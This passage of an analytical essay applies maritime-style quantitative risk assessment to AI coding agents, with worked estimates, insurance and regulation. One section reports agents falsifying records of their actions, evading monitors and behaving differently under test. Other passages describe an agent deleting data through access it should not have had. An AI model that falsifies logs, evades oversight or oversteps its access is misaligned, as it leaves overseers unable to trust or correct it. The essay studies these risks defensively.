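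Companies can also hire people to play the attacker, a practice called red teaming. The National Research Council reviewed US bioterrorism assessments and found that red teaming reveals vulnerabilities but does not directly help officials choose between defences. If a red team gets past the coding company's filter, the company learns that the filter can fail but still doesn't know how many attackers will try.

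### Models that alter the record

Unlike a ship's engine, an AI agent may be able to alter its own logs. In the Hugging Face incident, agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions because they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read those records. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified commands or results in roughly 7% of them. The changes it saw were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

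If an agent hides its actions, the total number of incidents can't be reliably estimated from those recorded. In the invented example, the monitor found 400 destructive commands, and the company assumed these were 40% of the total, or 1,000 commands. If a new version of the agent evaded the monitor more often, so that the monitor caught only 20%, the same 400 detections would correspond to 2,000 commands. Rates measured in replay are similarly unreliable if the model recognises that it is being tested.

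The company should store its logs where the agent can't change them, and compare them with records from other systems, such as the database's deletion history. It should also remeasure the monitor's catch rate for each version of the agent.

### Situations missing from the list

Nobody can list everything that customers will ask a general-purpose agent to do, so the sum over situations may leave out the one that matters most. Anchoring the total to the two recorded losses hides this omission, because the total includes any loss from an unlisted situation but the model assigns it to the listed ones. The company may then choose the wrong safeguard, and the model will not show the added risk if the unlisted situation becomes more common.

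A model without anchoring does not account for the missing risk. Jackson and colleagues report that some experts worry many current AI risk models therefore give only a lower bound on risk. Such a model can still help compare safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe enough.

Statisticians can estimate how much they are missing from the number of things they have seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

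chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the total number of incidents. Suppose the company examines 400 destructive commands and finds 30 different routes by which the agent got access it shouldn't have had. If 12 of those routes appear once, there is about a 3% chance that the next command will come by a new one. A related formula, f₁² / (2f₂), gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen types, where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If six routes appear twice, the company should expect at least 12 more.

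The estimate depends on how finely the company divides the types. If it treated every differently worded command as a new type, nearly every type would appear only once, and the estimate would approach 100%. The estimate also assumes that future use will resemble past use, so it doesn't account for what will happen when the agent gets a new tool.

A small share of incidents can cause a large share of the harm. If the 3% of incidents in which commands come by unseen routes are 50 times as likely as the rest to cause permanent loss, because nobody has built safeguards against them, they would cause about 60% of the losses.

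Analysts have to imagine the missing situations to identify them. A method by Wisakanto and colleagues, which Jackson and colleagues describe, works forward from a system's abilities and access, and backward from possible harms. For the coding agent, an analyst could start with a customer who has lost every copy of a database and ask which passwords or tokens could have deleted each copy. Asking this might have revealed the PocketOS token before an agent found it.

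Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. They point to a US terrorism insurance programme that requires insurers to do something similar. In one of its scenarios, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. Insurers must estimate their losses but not the likelihood of the attack, so the exercise is a better precedent for estimating severity than frequency. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can't remove the underlying ambiguity.

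### Harms with no event to count

A ship collision happens at a particular moment, but harm from an AI system can build up gradually. For example, an engineer who relies on a coding agent may slowly lose the ability to repair a database without it. The method's first step, defining a harm event, does not work for harm that has no specific date.

Medicine has faced similar problems, and Carpenter and colleagues write that it took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make drug harms countable. Doctors can now identify liver damage from laboratory results, for example, and researchers can compare how often it occurs with and without a drug.

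The coding company could test engineers on repairing a database unaided and count each failure as a harm event, but the number of events would depend heavily on the pass mark. Suppose 1,000 engineers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and their average falls from 75 to 70 after a year of using the agent. About 92 more engineers would fail if the pass mark were 60, but only about 17 more if it were 50. The company could avoid this problem by reporting the five-point fall instead, but it couldn't add that to a count of data losses.

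A study of whether engineers lose skills by relying on an agent needs a comparison group, since engineers may lose skills they rarely use even without the agent. Researchers could randomly assign some teams to work without the agent one day a week, then give everyone the same test. The results would also improve the main model, because if engineers become worse at recovering deleted data, each destructive command is more likely to cause permanent loss, even if the agent hasn't changed.

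### What AI operators can measure better

AI operators have several advantages over shipping analysts, including more data. The Alaskan team got few of its questionnaires back, whereas METR had its 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, enough to reconstruct how the attack spread. METR had so much material that it delegated much of the reading to AI agents it describes as often unreliable, and it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days.

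An agent's logs also don't cover what happens inside the customer's systems. Ziosi and colleagues divide the information available after release into where models are in use, how people use the applications, and what harm results. Companies disclose little about where models are in use, record usage inconsistently, and rarely link either to harm.

AI operators can also easily repeat a situation and run controlled experiments. The coding company can add a new warning to a random half of the agent's tasks, whereas no coast guard would withhold escort tugs from randomly chosen tankers. With the original 1,000 destructive commands a year, a warning that prevents 20% of them would leave about 400 in the half with the warning and 500 in the other, a gap that chance would rarely produce. If agents can influence one another, the company should assign the warning by customer instead of by task, so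 that agents with the warning don't affect agents without it.

Near misses accumulate quickly too, but companies don't always record them in a usable form. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones.

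### Whether classical risk assessment transfers

Touzet and colleagues argue that older industries' methods can work for AI if analysts adapt them. In 1975 a US study estimated the risk of reactor accidents by splitting them into smaller failures. Four years later, equipment failures and human errors combined in the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The new method was much better suited to predicting such accidents than the older pass-or-fail analysis, which had struggled with them. For AI, Touzet and colleagues recommend the same kind of splitting, with linked probabilities and frequent updates.

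Others doubt that adaptation is enough. Brown and Cox consider conventional risk assessment generally unjustified for terrorism. Carpenter and colleagues write that when analysts can't list the possible outcomes, "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning". The National Research Council's bioterrorism review said that one addition to a smallpox model offered illusory precision because the numbers behind it were so uncertain.

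The US Navy's submarine safety programme, which Touzet and colleagues also describe, goes further. It doesn't accept probability estimates as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them. Engineers must show through tests and measurements that a submarine meets fixed requirements. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combined fixed requirements with probability estimates. Even the submarine programme uses estimates for new technology such as lithium-ion batteries.

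It is hard to prove that an AI model itself meets a fixed requirement. According to He and colleagues, nobody has yet been able to prove that a driverless car will never crash, so they propose proving that the failure rate is below a set limit. Such a proof still depends on knowing how often different situations arise. For the coding agent, it is easier to place requirements on the systems around the model. If the agent has no means of deleting backups, the company doesn't need to estimate how often it will try. But this guarantee holds only if someone has found every password and token that would let the agent delete them.

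The two sides disagree partly because they have different risks in mind. Accidental deletions during ordinary work resemble shipping accidents fairly closely, and the company can check most of its estimates against logs and recovery drills. Brown and Cox's objection applies much more directly to SaferAI's models of deliberate cyberattacks. The coding company should report accidental losses and losses from attacks separately, because a combined total would be no more reliable than the estimate for attacks.

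## Who should build the model and which decisions it can support

The Prince William Sound study led to several changes. The oil companies stationed a more powerful tug, the Gulf Service, at Hinchinbrook Entrance to save disabled tankers in extreme weather. The escort operator adopted the revised escort scheme and put at least two people on the bridge of each tug instead of one, so that one could catch the other's mistakes. The Coast Guard began managing encounters between tankers and fishing boats, and the International Maritime Organization approved a tanker route with fewer turns.

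Merrick and colleagues estimate that the measures taken because of the study cut accident frequency by 68% and expected oil outflow by 51%. They had already credited earlier measures with a 75% cut since the Exxon Valdez spill. Together, these estimates imply a 92% reduction in accident frequency (1 − 0.25 × 0.32).

All of these percentages came from the model, and accident records could not have confirmed them for decades. There were two accidents between 1977 and 1995, or about one every nine years. At that rate, a decade would pass without an accident 33% of the time even if the new measures did nothing, and 70% of the time if they cut the rate by 68%. Part of the 68% may also reflect the unusual crowding by fishing boats in 1995, so the estimate may include a drop in risk that was already happening without the study's measures.

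The study's results didn't justify every purchase. The steering committee had asked whether the existing escort tugs could stop a drifting tanker from grounding in Valdez Narrows, and the study found that they could. The shipping companies still accepted proposals for two new tugs there because of what Merrick and colleagues call "other considerations". The tugs cost $30 million, and their designers drew heavily on the study.

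### The dispute over the steering committee

Merrick and colleagues give the joint steering committee much of the credit for these changes. Its members met the team every month, challenged its assumptions and asked for more detail. They accepted the simulation results unanimously and published the final report as their own. Environmentalists, fishermen and oil companies then wrote press briefings together. Busenberg, an outside researcher, interviewed ten participants, who all agreed that the process had helped the committee understand the technical side of risk assessment. According to Merrick and colleagues, the committee never pressed them to change a result merely because members disagreed with it.

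The National Research Council thought the study had lost its independence because of this closeness. The committee had to approve every decision unanimously, including those about assumptions, so the reviewers treated it as part of the study team. They called the study "less an independent analysis of risk" than an account of problems and remedies the parties had agreed on. They also warned that forceful members could have had too much influence, though they didn't identify any distorted results.

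They have stronger evidence about which safeguards the team considered. The National Research Council found that the study covered only measures that would avoid major disruption to the oil trade. The study did not analyse mandatory distances between vessels or changes in tanker speed, and its ground rules excluded removing the worst-performing shippers.

An AI company could easily limit its options in the same way. The invented coding company has compared approval rules but hasn't considered barring the agent from production. According to its model, a ban would remove 57% of expected losses, compared with 16% for requiring approval on every production task. The company may have good commercial reasons to reject a ban, but it should include one in the comparison so that everyone can see how much risk production access adds.

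The reviewers could not check the company data behind the Alaskan results because the team had destroyed the combined database. Grabowski, a member of the team, explains that participants needed to keep confidential data from the public and from competitors. The shippers might have supplied nothing without a promise of confidentiality, but the team could have kept that promise by leaving a sealed copy with a third party. Later analysts could then have rerun the model.

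The two sides were partly judging different things. Unanimous acceptance helped get the measures adopted, but it isn't evidence that the accident estimates were right. The National Research Council recommended limiting the committee to setting and monitoring goals and helping collect information. That seems a little too strict, because committee members had caught traffic rules that the team had programmed wrongly. Interested parties should be able to challenge any assumption, but an independent analyst should decide whether to change it.

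### Who holds the data and chooses the experts

Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought AI developers should build at least the basic risk model, and outside evaluators should then test it with independent information. This division makes sense for the coding company, which has the task logs and knows how the agent works. But the company also has a reason to prefer a low estimate, so outside evaluators need enough access to produce a different one.

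The same workshop warned against letting an organisation work for a developer and later audit it. The Alaskan study came close to a similar conflict. Det Norske Veritas staff who had experience introducing a safety management programme estimated how much that programme would reduce human error. They may have been the best-informed people available, but someone unconnected to the programme should have checked their figure.

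The choice of experts raises the same problem. In Alaska, the shipping companies, the escort operator and members of the steering committee provided the mariners who answered the questionnaires. If the coding company picks the database administrators, it may favour customers with good backups because they are the easiest to work with. An outside analyst could instead draw names at random from the customer list and ensure that the sample includes customers who have lost data.

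Workshop participants favoured publishing the general findings and giving the details to trusted technical bodies. The coding company could publish its definition of a loss, its list of situations and the range for its harm rate. An auditor would also get the incident counts and each expert's answers, under a confidentiality agreement. The exact routes the agent took to live databases should stay private until the company has closed them. Jackson and colleagues also report support for legally protecting companies that disclose a risk in good faith before fixing it, since they may otherwise keep quiet.

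The company also needs to decide in advance what will require it to rerun the model, and to let someone outside the product team order a rerun. In 2005 Grabowski proposed a new Alaskan assessment that would compare 1996 with 2006 and take 26 months to produce a final report. If the coding company releases a new version every three months, a study that slow would describe an agent no longer in use.

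### How much precision each decision needs

A model that is good enough for one decision can be useless for another. Jackson and colleagues suggest that rough or low estimates may be enough for choosing between safeguards, but that enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper limits. The table lists the coding company's decisions roughly from least to most demanding.

| Decision | What the model has to get right |
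|---|---|
| Choosing what to log | Which missing figure matters most |
| Ranking safeguards | Which one prevents more harm |
| Limiting a rollout | A cautious upper limit on the rate |
| Paying for a safeguard | The number and cost of the losses it prevents |
| Pricing insurance | The rate and cost of all losses, with their uncertainty |
| Proving that risk is below a threshold | An upper limit that includes unlisted situations |

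A model full of guesses can help the company choose what to log, even if the true loss rate is unknown. The estimated benefit of requiring approval in production ranged from 16% to 47%, depending on whether approval matters more there than in a sandbox, so the company should record what reviewers stop in each setting.

Ranking safeguards takes more evidence. The National Research Council trusted the Alaskan rankings more than the absolute numbers, but its executive summary said the study was not rigorous enough to compare alternative measures. The Council also judged findings individually. It agreed that the conclusion about traffic rules followed from the data and the model, but had little confidence in the one about human performance. The coding company should likewise judge each comparison by the evidence behind it, because some comparisons in a ranking may be stronger than others.

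A rollout limit needs only a cautious upper estimate, because a limit that is too low only delays the release. The upper end of the company's 90% interval is 5.5 losses per 10 million tasks. If the company assumes that a new version could be twice as dangerous, and accepts at most about a one-in-ten chance of a loss during the first stage, it can run that stage for about 90,000 tasks. At the old rate, these would produce about nine unauthorised destructive commands. If the new version issued such commands twice as often, the company would have about an 80% chance of noticing before it expanded the release. It could still miss a change that made the commands more dangerous but no more common.

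Deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price requires absolute numbers. Requiring approval for all production tasks would prevent between 0.09 and 0.9 losses a year. At an invented average cost of $110,000 per loss, that would save between $10,000 and $99,000 a year. If the extra reviewing cost $50,000 a year, the company couldn't tell from the model whether the rule would pay for itself, even if it were sure that the rule reduced losses. It might still reasonably adopt the rule to protect its customers.

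The National Research Council had the same objection to using the Alaskan results for cost-benefit analysis. Merrick and colleagues point out that their $2 million study cost very little compared with the $2 billion clean-up after the Exxon Valdez. The study would pay for itself by lowering the chance of one such spill by a tenth of a percentage point, and showing this takes little precision. The $30 million tugs would have to lower that chance by 1.5 percentage points, and a model anchored to two accidents can't reliably detect a difference that small.

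### Insurance in 2026

An insurer has to set a price even when the rate is uncertain. The coding company's average estimate of 2.5 losses a year, at $110,000 each, gives expected claims of $275,000. If the insurer charged that amount, there would be a 42% chance that the true rate was high enough for the policy to lose money on average. To cut that chance to 10%, the insurer would have to charge about $510,000, before adding its own expenses and profit.

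The insurer could lower its price to about $350,000, at the same level of confidence, if it used the 40 deletions and 200 recovery drills from the earlier example instead of the two losses. The company therefore has a financial reason to share its near misses, as long as the insurer doesn't treat careful reporting as a sign of danger.

Many insurers are excluding AI risk instead of pricing it. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing such exclusions in August. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Other policies don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this could lead to disputed claims. In *Arising Out of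 AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions too.

Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to give underwriters the evidence to price AI risk, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) also reports her claim that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in this gap in cover, but the other reports also describe exclusions spreading.

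Insurers have little useful claims data. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. An insurer could learn something from it about copyright claims, but almost nothing about how often a coding agent destroys a customer's database.

One response is for the insurer to collect its own data. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, wants to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, as Insurance Business reported in *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). This would give the insurer the usage logs and records of near misses that public databases lack. The insurer would also lose money if it underestimated the risk, which makes it a more credible judge than a developer selling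 its own product. But a few years of monitoring without a major loss wouldn't show how likely its clients are to suffer losses at the same time.

### Proving that a risk is below a threshold

Suppose the coding company wants to promise fewer than one loss per 10 million tasks. To support that promise with 95% confidence from its records alone, it would need 30 million tasks without a loss, which would take three years at its present level of use. This method is impractical for rarer harms, because showing that a catastrophe happens less than once in 1,000 years of operation would take 3,000 years without one.

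Developers of the most capable models mostly use a different kind of threshold, based on what a model can do. Jackson and colleagues describe safety frameworks that call for safeguards, or a pause in deployment, once tests show that a model's capabilities have reached a set level. If a model clearly can't help anyone build a weapon, its developer doesn't need to estimate how often people will try. But once the model can help, the capability test doesn't show whether the safeguards are good enough, so the developer needs to estimate how often they will fail and what would follow.

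The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the law. It covers models that pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a developer that signs must model and estimate each systemic risk it identifies, specify what level of risk is acceptable, and use this to decide whether to go ahead. It must also send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

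CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes the estimate as an assessment of each risk's probability and severity. The commitment doesn't require the estimate to be a number. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule the risk out. Since developers specify their own criteria for acceptable risk, much depends on how closely the AI Office examines them. The European Commission was due to gain enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

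California's SB 53 requires less. It concerns catastrophic risks, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large frontier developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to review that framework at least once a year. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The section does not require developers to give a numerical probability.

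The law avoids one of the Alaskan study's mistakes. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. California also requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator with the legal power to demand it could check the original evidence.

Neither set of rules would require the coding company to estimate how often its agent destroys customers' data. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* applies to providers of the underlying models, not to other companies that build systems with them, and the company's losses are far too small to meet California's definition of catastrophe. An insurer, or a customer deciding whether to let the agent into production, is more likely to ask for a harm rate.
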